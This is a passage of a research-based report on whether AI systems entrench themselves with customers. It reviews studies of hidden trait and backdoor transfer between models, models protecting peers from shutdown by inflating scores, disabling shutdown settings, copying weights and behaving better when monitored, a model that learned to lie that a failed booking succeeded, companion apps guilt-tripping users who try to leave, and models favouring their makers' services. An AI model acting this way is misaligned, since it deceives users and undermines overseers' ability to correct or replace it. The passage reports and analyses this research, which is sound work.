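2. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining numbers, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student named cats much more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

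The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model. Later research helps explain why. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), most of the transfer comes from the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes). For example, a cat-loving teacher occasionally favours a different digit from an owl-loving one. Learning to reproduce those digits pushes a student with the same base model towards the teacher's trait. A student with a different base model presumably doesn't link the digits to the trait in the same way.

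*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this limit directly with two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen. After training on numbers from OLMo teachers, Qwen students chose:

- cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training;
- dogs in 5.2%, compared with 10.1%;
- tigers in 2.6%, compared with 8.4%.

The traits also did not transfer from Qwen to OLMo. A test of three animals and two models is too small to rule out transfer between other developers' models, but the result supports the original limit.

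Even with a shared base, the training method and system prompt can weaken or remove the effect. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, which saves computing resources by leaving a model's original parameters fixed and learning a small addition to them. The trait transferred best when this addition was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. How often the trait appeared also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9% when tested without one. Another, trained with a prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 97.9% of answers with that prompt and in 0.9% with Qwen's usual one.

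Each pair of tests used the same model parameters, yet a different system prompt almost eliminated the trait. If W sells the same model as the insurer's old vendor, the insurer might still see a habit vanish after the move and wrongly conclude that W had supplied a different model.

Other studies suggest that models can pass on more than a taste for animals. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) and a propensity to hack in a simulated environment also transferred, although the effect was sensitive to the exact setup. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that a trait in the teacher can produce a different but related trait in the student. An inspector who looked only for the old model's exact habit might therefore miss what its successor had learned.

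Hidden transfer is thus more likely when V upgrades its own model than when the insurer moves to another developer's model. It could still happen after a change of vendor if V and W had both built on the same open model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify hidden traits from the changes LoRA training makes to a student model, without access to the training data. W could use a similar check if it had both the base model and the LoRA weights. But these experiments concern traits that researchers chose in advance, and none tested whether a goal of staying in place passes from one model to another.

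### Whether AI models protect one another

W's model might need no contact with the old one if models from different developers already shared a tendency to protect other AI systems. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (ICML 2026), Potter and colleagues tested for this tendency in eight models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese developers. Each test gave a model a task that, if completed honestly, would lead to the shutdown or deletion of another AI agent, its "peer".

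In one scenario, the model scored its peer's answers, and company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold. The peer's true score was below it. In another, the model had to move recent files off a server that was about to close and leave behind older files, which included the peer's parameters. The model also learned how its peer had behaved in earlier trust games. In the version with a memory file, the file listed a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

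All eight models protected their peers in some way. They inflated scores, disabled shutdown settings, behaved better when they expected monitoring, or copied the peer's parameters to another server. Protection was more common for cooperative peers, at rates of up to 99%, but it also occurred for uncooperative ones. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompt did not mention preservation.

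The 99% is the highest rate for any combination of model and behaviour, not a typical one. The researchers also adjusted some rates for mistakes that models would have made anyway. For score inflation, they used

rate = share inflated when shutdown was at stake − share inflated when it was not.

If a model inflated 70% of scores under the shutdown policy and 10% without it, its rate would be 60 percentage points.

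The peer normally came from the same developer as the agent. According to the supplement to *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a Gemini agent's peer in the default setup was another Gemini agent, so the 99% is no evidence that W's agent would protect V's. In this follow-up, the same group also tested Gemini and Claude models with peers that had another developer's name, an open model's name or an invented name. The supplement describes this comparison but does not give the rates. Even high rates would leave some doubt about the cause, because the peer was only a name and a history in a file.

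Some of the copying might also have been ordinary caution, since a careful administrator might have backed up a large model file too. In one scenario, the default instructions told the model to clear a server's disk but did not forbid copying files elsewhere first. The follow-up therefore added a version in which company policy stated that nobody needed the files any more, and compared the peer's parameters with a customer database. Caution is a much weaker explanation for a model that gives a failing agent a passing score.

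Other researchers have since repeated the main experiments with five of the eight models. They confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios, including the stronger protection of cooperative peers, but not its size. Their rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but their rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original group also got different results when it reran Gemini 3 Flash, possibly because Google had changed the hosted model.

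The replication also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across the four models tested, protection did not differ significantly between AI peers and human colleagues. This counts against loyalty among AI systems as an explanation, because a loyal model should protect another AI more than a person with the same record. A general reluctance to harm a colleague would explain both results. Duke University's *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) similarly suggests that models may have absorbed human ideas about loyalty from their training data, or may be applying safety training about avoiding harm too broadly.

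The comparison doesn't prove that models treat AI and human colleagues identically, because with 50 runs in each condition and rates near 50%, a single comparison could easily miss a difference of less than about 20 percentage points. Even if the treatment is equal, the behaviour isn't necessarily harmless. If W's agent had to assess V's old agent during a trial period, it might be too generous, just as it might be to a human claims handler.

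Models also seem to differ in how they respond to a shutdown decision. Of the four models Yang tested in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, some overrode the decision, some refused to take part and some complied fully. In the replication, more reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective but GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 less so. However, Yang found that mentioning a peer could make a model protect itself much more often, raising the rate from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. An agent that complied with shutdown when tested alone might therefore behave differently in a department that runs several agents.

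### A shared taste for AI

The evidence that AI models share a preference for AI-written text is stronger. Laurito and colleagues studied this in a 2025 PNAS paper, an early version of which was titled *AI-AI Bias* (2024). They paired human-written versions of 109 product descriptions, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries with AI-written ones. Five models then chose between the two versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Because the AI text might have been better, the researchers counted a preference for it as bias only if it was stronger than human judges' preference for the same text.

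For products, the models chose AI-written descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than the human judges did. Every model chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77% of the time, compared with 36% for people.

Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, asked whether each model also favoured its own writing. Let y_ij be how often model *j* chose text by model *i* over the human text. Żatuchin's analysis separates this into

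y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij,

where μ is the average, a_i is the general appeal of model *i*'s text, b_j is model *j*'s general liking for AI text, and e_ij is noise. The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own text and 0 otherwise, so γ measures any extra preference for its own writing.

Across the three types of text, γ was only 1.9 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. The analysis would probably have detected an effect of 3.4 points or more, but could have missed a smaller one. Żatuchin is also affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, but used Laurito and colleagues' public data and reproduced all their published values. The result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that some models favor successors from their own developer, since choosing a piece of prose is different from recommending a replacement.

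This preference could help the old agent's notes survive. If W's agent had to choose between the notes and a manual the claims handlers had written, it might favor the notes, even if it ran on a model from another developer. This extrapolates from short descriptions to working documents, and the experiments used models as old as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

News reports that chatbots' advice favours AI come from a different study, *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026). The researchers asked 11 models for five recommendations on what to study, which career to pursue, where to invest or what business to start. AI appeared in 75% of the lists and usually came first in those lists. The researchers call this "prominence" rather than bias because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

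The evidence of bias comes from questions with known answers. The models overestimated salaries for AI jobs by 11.0% on average, compared with 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title to an AI-related one, the predicted salary rose by about 10%, although the real AI jobs in those pairs paid only 2.7% more. The models also overestimated how many degrees and other credentials AI programmes awarded, by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes. All 11 models showed the bias for both salaries and credentials.

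Such optimism could affect a decision to stop using AI altogether. Suppose the insurer asked W's agent whether to hire back twenty claims handlers. An agent that overestimated the value of AI might advise against it, and a second opinion from another vendor's agent might contain the same error. But Trabelsi and colleagues did not test advice about keeping an AI system, and the bias they found could come from enthusiastic writing about AI in the training data, without the models having any aim.

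### A habit, an artefact or a goal

Habits, artefacts and goals can all outlast a contract with V, but only a persisting goal could amount to self-entrenchment:

| What persists | Example at the insurer | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| A habit: a regular way of responding | W's agent trusts AI-written notes more than the staff manual | Different instructions, further training or another model |
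| An artefact: something the old system produced | W's agent follows an old note against reopening claims | Correcting or deleting the note |
| A goal of the system's own | After staff delete the note, W's agent finds other ways to keep the claims closed | Removing whichever part of the system carries the goal |

An artefact can serve the old agent's goal without passing that goal on to the new agent. If the old agent wrote the note to protect its settlements from reversal, W's agent would protect them by following the note, but would have no reason to continue once it was gone. A file could also state the goal itself. If a note contained an instruction for future agents to prevent reversals by any available means, W's agent might pursue an outcome that no developer or user had assigned, although deleting the file might be enough to stop it.

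The peer-preservation study comes closest to showing a goal. Potter and colleagues describe protecting a peer as an "unassigned goal" that can override the user's instructions, but their experiments covered single tasks at a fictional company and did not test whether a goal carried over from one vendor's system to another's. The models also protected human colleagues in similar ways, which suggests a habit of leniency. None of the studies of text preferences, career advice or subliminal learning shows an AI system making itself harder to remove to serve a goal of its own.

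### What portability rules can reach

When portability law guarantees a more complete export, that export is more likely to include any obstacle in the old agent's files. The insurer needs the right to take everything and a practical way to leave some of it out.

The insurer could ask V to separate claim records from the notes and code the agent wrote, with labels showing who wrote each item and when. W could then import the records at once and hold back the notes until somebody had reviewed them. If the review cost £120,000, the insurer's gain from W's improved offer would fall from £300,000 to £180,000 over three years, so moving would still be worthwhile. A law requiring V to label the files would make the review cheaper.

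Erasure matters too, since V may keep its own copy of the agent's memory after the insurer leaves. Dorri and Zwick expect less harm where the law enforces both portability and erasure. They also recommend giving both sides equal access to the records and keeping memories from one setting out of others. For the insurer, keeping settings separate could mean that W's agent never sees the old agent's comments on the migration, even if it needs the notes on individual claims.

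No export rule can remove a tendency that is already in W's model. The insurer would have to ask W which model it sells, which base model it was built from, and whether its training used the old model's outputs. W may not know the answer to the last question if it buys the model from a developer that keeps its training data secret.

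## How engagement and retention incentives produce the same pattern

A model may discourage users from leaving because of its developer's commercial incentives. Developers earn more when users return, and some train their models on signals that correlate with return visits. This training can produce behaviour that looks like self-entrenchment even if the model has no goal of its own.

### From a metric to a habit

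A company tracks something that tends to rise with revenue, such as return visits, conversation length or user approval. It scores the model's replies on that measure, often with a reward model, a second network that predicts the score, and then adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If replies that discourage users from leaving score well, the model learns to give them, even if nobody asked for the tactic and the model doesn't represent its own survival.

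Suppose V records whether customers who ask its claims agent about exporting data are still customers three months later. The agent usually gives plain instructions (reply A), but one time in ten it first lists what the customer would lose by moving (reply B). Of the customers who get reply A, 80% stay, compared with 88% of those who get reply B. If each round of training favours replies in proportion to their success, the odds of reply B after *t* rounds are

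odds(t) = (1/9) × (0.88/0.80)^t = (1/9) × 1.1^t.

Reply B becomes the more common reply after 24 rounds and makes up 93% of replies after 50. V's staff might notice only that more customers were staying. Real training is less tidy, but it also makes high-scoring replies more common, whether they helped the customer or just delayed them.

### Training on real users' reactions

Meta has published an unusually clear example of these steps. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies receive one. They chose hearts partly because hearts correlated with retention. A 10-point rise in the share of first-day replies with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week.

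The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict hearts. They then trained versions of a Llama model on a mixture of rewards, with a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.3 for safety, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the rate of hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and 28% at the higher one. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Both versions trained with hearts scored worse on safety than the one trained without them, and the version with the higher weight also lost more helpfulness.

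When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model began to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give a heart as they end a conversation, so a warm goodbye scored well. A model that aimed to keep people talking would have little reason to say goodbye. This model had learned to get hearts, even though Meta had chosen that metric partly because it correlated with retention. The correlation doesn't show that extra hearts brought more people back.

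*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project that aimed at retention more openly, in which Chai Research tried to make its companion app's chatbot hold users' attention. Retention over 30 days takes a month to measure, so the researchers trained reward models on quicker signals. One of these counted a reply as engaging if the user sent at least K more messages after it. When K is 1, the last reply in every conversation counts as a failure, even if it is a polite goodbye to someone who has to go to work.

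Chai's chatbot drafted several replies to each message, and a reward model picked the one with the highest score. In live tests, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Some users may simply have enjoyed the better replies. The method did not change the chatbot's parameters. The tendency to prolong conversations came from the reward model's selection among drafts, so Chai could have ended it by switching that model off.

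### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI did something similar without intending the result. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The small group of users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the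 update because of the favourable results. Its first account of the episode, copied on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

This is OpenAI's early diagnosis, and the update included several changes, so the ratings may not have been the main cause. The episode also concerns user approval rather than retention. Still, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and the company released a sycophantic model anyway because its measurements looked good. V could likewise forbid its agent to discourage migration and then train it on a measure that rewards the agent for doing so.

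Researchers had warned about training models on user feedback. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The simulated users couldn't see the failure and disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the first model stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

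In another setting, users wanted support for harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. The model learned to encourage the users who would reward encouragement, even when they were only 2% of all users, and to give the others proper advice. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change.

Williams and colleagues used only simulated users, which they designed to be exploitable, so their results show what such training can do but not how often it does it. Since then, Meta has trained on real users' reactions, and OpenAI has released a model trained partly on users' ratings. Both cases confirm the milder part of the warning, that approval training shifts a model's tone and makes it more agreeable, but neither showed a model singling out vulnerable users.

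### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

Companion apps show behaviour much closer to obstructing an exit. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each app. Two people judged whether each response was emotionally manipulative. The rates were:

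- PolyBuzz: 59.0%
- Talkie: 57.0%
- Replika: 31.0%
- Character.ai: 26.5%
- Chai: 13.5%
- Flourish: 0%

The average without Flourish was 37.4%. The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people, who chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could then stay up to 10 more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the same exchanges, set in a fictional app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The first column of figures below gives each tactic's share of the manipulative replies in the apps. A reply could use more than one tactic.

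| Response to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to leave the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34.2% | 0.98 | 47.9 |
| Pleads with the user not to abandon it | 21.1% | 0.93 | 70.0 |
| Presses the user to answer | 19.8% | 1.46 | 60.2 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 15.5% | 3.60 | 43.0 |
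| Describes holding the user back | 13.4% | 1.59 | 73.8 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but apparently not because they were enjoying it. The hint worked through curiosity, and the other tactics partly through anger. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. The hint worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so it didn't depend on a long relationship.

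The tactics carried very different risks for the company. When the companion described grabbing the user by the arm, people were much more likely to say they would leave the app or warn others about it. Their agreement that the company deserved to be sued rose from 17 to 37 on a 100-point scale. The hint kept people longest and did not detectably worsen any of these measures. A company that trained on engagement and also watched for complaints could therefore end up with a companion that uses the hint, even if nobody there had thought of it.

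De Freitas and colleagues examined the apps' replies, not how the companies had trained the apps. The companies may have trained them to retain users, written the tactics into the apps' instructions, or used models that had learned clingy farewells from fiction. A marketing department would probably not have chosen pleas and threats that make customers want to leave, which suggests that at least some of these replies were unplanned.

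The differences between apps don't settle whether a company's aims shape how its app behaves. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had a rate of zero, which the researchers take as support for that view. But Flourish is a single app and differs from the others in many ways. Among the other five, Chai had the lowest rate, even though it had published its efforts to lengthen conversations. By 2025, Chai may have changed the filter it described in 2023, or it may have found other ways to keep people talking.

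### When users wanted GPT-4o and OpenAI didn't

A vendor usually gains when customers become attached to its model. With GPT-4o, the vendor's interests and the users' attachment came apart:

- **7 August 2025:** OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying users within days.
- **29 January 2026:** OpenAI announced that it would retire the model.
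- **13 February 2026:** It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Business and education customers could use it inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI (2026) said in its January announcement that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models had gained the warmth and creative support people had asked for. It also said that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) quotes a November 2025 post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it "dies soon".

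The protest took place on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to the model, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. Lai concludes that the forced removal of choice also helped turn individual complaints into a campaign for users' rights.

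Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% its style or the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 2.3% of the posts Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives.

These figures describe the people who protested, not ChatGPT's users in general. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts and those Wu studied from 6,270, and people may exaggerate their feelings in public. Wu also used another OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to classify the posts.

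Attachment to GPT-4o differed from lock-in to OpenAI, but the two would have been hard to separate before August 2025, because anyone who wanted the model in ChatGPT had to use OpenAI's service. Once OpenAI removed the model, users loyal to it became a problem for the company. In one post that Lai reproduces, a user wondered whether it was time to get used to Gemini, Google's model. Customers who were only locked in to a vendor would grumble and accept its next model, but customers attached to the old model might leave because of the upgrade.

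GPT-4o's behaviour arguably made it harder to remove, since its warmth helped create a following and the users' protest kept it available for another six months. But there is no evidence that the model behaved warmly for that reason, or that doing so served a goal of its own. Lai and Wu studied what users posted, not what GPT-4o had said to them. Training on approval can explain the model's warmth without any motive to avoid retirement. GPT-4o wrote its own eulogy at the launch of GPT-5, but it did so at OpenAI's request. If a user asked the model to draft a petition, the goal would likewise be the user's.

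The April 2025 update can't explain the attachment by itself either. OpenAI had withdrawn that update more than three months before the protest began, so people were defending a different version of the model.

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. This would be a safety problem even if the model had no aim. A developer that discovered a dangerous flaw in a popular model might hesitate to withdraw it for fear that customers would object.

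### What the behaviour can't tell an observer

Three of the behaviours that might seem to reveal an AI system's wish to stay have a commercial explanation too:

| Behaviour | Why retention training could produce it | Why a goal of the system's own could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Discouraging departure | Customers who hear reasons to stay renew more often | Removal would end the system's influence over its goal |
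| Flattering the user | People approve of agreeable replies and may return for more | A manager who likes the system is less likely to replace it |
| Encouraging reliance | People who depend on the system use it more | A department that can't work without the system can't easily remove it |

Let B be one of these behaviours, H the hypothesis that it is a habit learned from retention training, and G the hypothesis that it serves the system's own goal. By Bayes' rule,

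P(G | B) / P(H | B) = [P(G) / P(H)] × [P(B | G) / P(B | H)].

The last fraction compares how likely the behaviour is under each hypothesis. If it is equally likely under both, the fraction is 1, and seeing the behaviour doesn't change the odds that the AI has a goal of its own rather than a habit.

For example, suppose an auditor at the insurer starts with a 10% chance that the agent has a retention habit, a 1% chance that it has a goal of its own, and an 89% chance that it has neither. These figures are invented. An agent with the habit or the goal would advise against moving to W 60% of the time, while an agent with neither would do so 10% of the time, out of honest caution. After this advice, the auditor should put the chance of a habit at about 39% and the chance of a goal of its own at about 4%.

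The auditor now has more reason to worry that the AI has a goal of its own, but a habit is still ten times as likely. Seeing the same behaviour repeatedly would eventually rule out honest caution, but it would never raise the chance of such a goal above 9%. For that, the auditor would need evidence that is more likely if the AI has such a goal than if it has a habit.

The calculation is simplified because it treats the two explanations as mutually exclusive. A system could have both a retention habit and a goal of its own, or the vendor could have told it to retain customers.

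### Whether a retention habit could become a goal

Suppose V rewards its agent whenever a customer renews. The agent could learn to use certain phrases, to keep customers with V, or to keep its own model in use. As long as V sells only one model, all of these may earn similar rewards. They lead to different behavior when V wants to replace the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. An agent that had learned to keep customers with V would help them move to V's next model. An agent that obstructed the upgrade would be pursuing the continued use of its own model, which V had neither wanted nor assigned. The CoinRun agent made a comparable mistake. The coin was always at the end of the level during training, and the agent learned to run to the end instead of collecting the coin.

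Williams and colleagues found that harmful behaviour learned from feedback in one situation consistently carried over to similar situations, and often to quite different ones. Training also changed how the models reasoned. When the researchers let a model write private notes before answering, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, although the training had not included such notes. A claims agent that had learned to treat staying with V as best for the insurer might do the same when it met obstacles that were not in its training. Williams and colleagues also expect manipulation to become more effective as developers get better at training models on long-term results, which reward planning.

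However, the same experiments give reasons to doubt that this has happened. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the models did not become noticeably more harmful. The scenarios did not include replacement, so the models had no chance to learn that avoiding it would be rewarded. Williams and colleagues also caution that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, which makes it hard to infer an intention from that reasoning.

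Meta's results support this. Learning to write "Sending Love!" because it scores well is much simpler than planning to keep users. Han and colleagues note that long-term signals such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual replies than hearts are. As long as developers train models on quick reactions, they are more likely to get flattery than a months-long plan to keep users.

For now, a learned habit is therefore a better-supported explanation than a goal of the agent's own. Such a goal would become more plausible if V rewarded agents for renewals over a whole year and gave them access to customers' email, because an agent could then earn more reward by noticing a planned replacement early and acting on it. The renewal figures would probably look excellent, and V might have no reason to investigate until it tried to retire the model.

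## When models favour their own maker's products

An AI agent can make a customer more dependent on V without discouraging it from leaving. Suppose the insurer asks its claims agent to write a program that reads scanned claim forms and stores the results. Several companies sell suitable text-recognition and database services, and the agent picks V's for both. If the insurer later moves to W, it will have to rewrite the program or keep paying V for those services.

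This behaviour lies between vendor lock-in and self-entrenchment. The AI system chooses the obstacle, possibly without anyone at V knowing. But the insurer comes to depend on V's services and would still need V's database if V replaced the agent's model, so V gains whether or not the system stays.

### Choosing services while writing code

*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 programming scenarios, such as storing files or translating text, in which several companies offered comparable services. Ten of the models had ties to Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM or Alibaba (OpenAI's models counted as Microsoft's because of the companies' partnership). The other three, from DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, had no known ties to these companies and served as controls.

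The controls matter because some services are popular with every model. In a scenario about sending messages between programs, all the models used Google's service except Amazon's models, which used Amazon's. A Google model that picked Google there would not be showing favouritism. The researchers therefore measured

bias = Σ w_s × (p_s − c_s),

where p_s is how often a model chose its own maker's services in scenario *s*, c_s is how often the controls chose those same services, and w_s is the scenario's share of the model's outputs. If a Google model chose Google 60% of the time and the controls did so 45% of the time, the bias would be 15 percentage points.

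In the first test, the models wrote 15,600 short pieces of code. Six of the ten affiliated models showed a statistically significant bias, including at least one from each company. In the second test, ten of the models worked as agents and wrote a ten-file project in each of 2,000 runs. All seven affiliated models in this test favoured their makers, and for six of them the bias was significantly larger than in the first test.

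| Model | Maker | Bias in short pieces of code | Bias in agent projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 points | +39.2 points |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 points | +30.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 points | +18.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Below zero | +16.3 points |

Showing the models a list of alternatives did not reliably reduce their bias. In the agent projects, it cut Nova Pro's from 51.0 points to 10.6 but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 13.1 to 19.6.

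An agent's first choice may also shape its later ones. Four of the ten files in each project had little to do with the first. A messaging project, for example, also needed code to translate text and check it for unsafe content, and the model could have used another company's services for that. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google for the first file in 75.6% of runs, and in those runs Google's services made up 90.3% of its choices in the four later files.

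That figure alone doesn't show that the first choice caused the later ones, because a model that preferred Google everywhere would produce the same pattern. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus provides better evidence. It started with Alibaba in only 4.5% of runs, but in those runs Alibaba made up 77.8% of its later choices. A constant preference wouldn't explain that jump. However, 4.5% is only about nine runs, and they may have come from scenarios that suited Alibaba.

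Small choices like these could add up for the insurer. If its agent wrote 50 components with a bias of 39.2 percentage points, about 20 more of them would depend on V than with a neutral model. At an invented cost of £5,000 each to rewrite, those 20 would add £100,000 to the switching cost, a third of what the insurer stands to gain from W's improved offer. A manager who approved the components one at a time would see that the code worked, but not that dependence on V was growing.

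### Recommending, reviewing and judging

Models also favour their makers slightly when people ask which AI product to use. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank competing products for uses such as coding, mathematics and scientific reasoning. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results would justify, equivalent to gaining one place in every five rankings. OpenAI's models favoured their maker most. This bias could matter when two products are competing for first place, but benchmarks are an imperfect guide to which product suits a customer.

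*The Quiet Bundling* suggests that the bias depends on the job. The research behind *The Quiet Bundling* began with a class in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, built a panel of five companies' models and made Claude its chairman. The researchers then tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.3 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, in three roles:

- **Code reviewer.** The agents graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither meaningfully favoured code labelled as its own maker's, and both gave slightly higher grades to code labelled as human.
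- **Programmer choosing a supplier.** The agents completed 25 programs that needed to call an AI model. With a free choice, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and Codex used OpenAI's almost every time.
- **Designer of an evaluation.** The agents appointed models to judge matters such as contract disputes and clinical trial results. When the prompt listed no candidates, both almost always appointed their own model.

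A reviewer can examine the code, so the label adds little information. An agent choosing between two similar suppliers has less evidence to compare, so a bias can more easily determine its choice.

The researchers also told the agents that a competitor was better. Codex mostly changed its choice and Claude did not. But when the researchers ran the same Claude model directly, without Claude Code around it, its preference for Anthropic largely disappeared:

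| Choice | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | The same model without Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Used Anthropic's software kit | More than 80% | 22% |
| Used it even though the prompt described OpenAI's as better | 88% | 16% |
| Appointed itself judge even though the prompt recommended a competitor | 92% | 7% |

Claude Code gives the model a system prompt and a list of "skills", one of which covers building with Anthropic's kit. In one reasoning trace, the model cited that skill as a reason to choose Anthropic. It also wrote that the benchmark figures in the prompt seemed designed to push it towards OpenAI. The researchers had in fact made the figures up. But doubts about the figures can't explain most of the difference, because without Claude Code the model usually chose OpenAI.

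### Giving a model a different identity

Telling a model that somebody else made it is a more direct way to test whether its preference depends on its maker. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave models a list of positive words such as "love" and negative words such as "war", and asked them to put one of two AI models' names after each. A model with no preference would favour itself for about 50% of the words. On their public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured themselves for 87–98%.

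When the researchers used GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, the preference disappeared. The website apparently gives the model a hidden instruction that begins by identifying it as ChatGPT, and the programming interface does not. Without that instruction, GPT-4o seemed unable to identify itself. It answered "Claude 2.0" when asked which version of Claude it was, though this was a leading question.

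The researchers then added one line to the prompt that gave the model an identity. GPT-4o favoured GPT over Gemini for:

- 53% of words with no identity line;
- 94% when the line identified it as ChatGPT;
- 0.2% when the line identified it as Gemini.

Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured Gemini over GPT for 99% of words when identified by its own name and 56% when identified as GPT, so its preference disappeared but did not reverse. The effect extended to the models' makers. GPT-4o favoured OpenAI over Google for 98% of words when identified as ChatGPT and 10% when given the rival identity. The models' attitudes to the companies' chief executives changed less.

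The assigned identity also affected business advice. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated a security product, a medical chatbot and a job candidate who had praised one of the models. In 20 of 24 comparisons, they gave a significantly higher rating to the option that matched their assigned identity. The differences were mostly small. As ChatGPT, GPT-4o gave a GPT-powered medical chatbot an average safety rating of 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. As Gemini, it gave the GPT-powered chatbot 4.57 and the Gemini-powered one 5.12.

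Pinkowish, in *LLMs Play Favorites*, tested newer models on a task closer to the insurer's. In more than 5,000 runs, four models acted as a purchasing agent at a fictional company and chose between proposals from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. The proposals were identical except for the vendor's name. Telling a model who had made it changed which vendor it recommended, even though the statement was usually false. However, both OpenAI models also favoured OpenAI when the prompt named no creator. The order of the proposals also affected the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first or last of the four in 70% of runs, but Pinkowish rotated the order so that this didn't help any one vendor.

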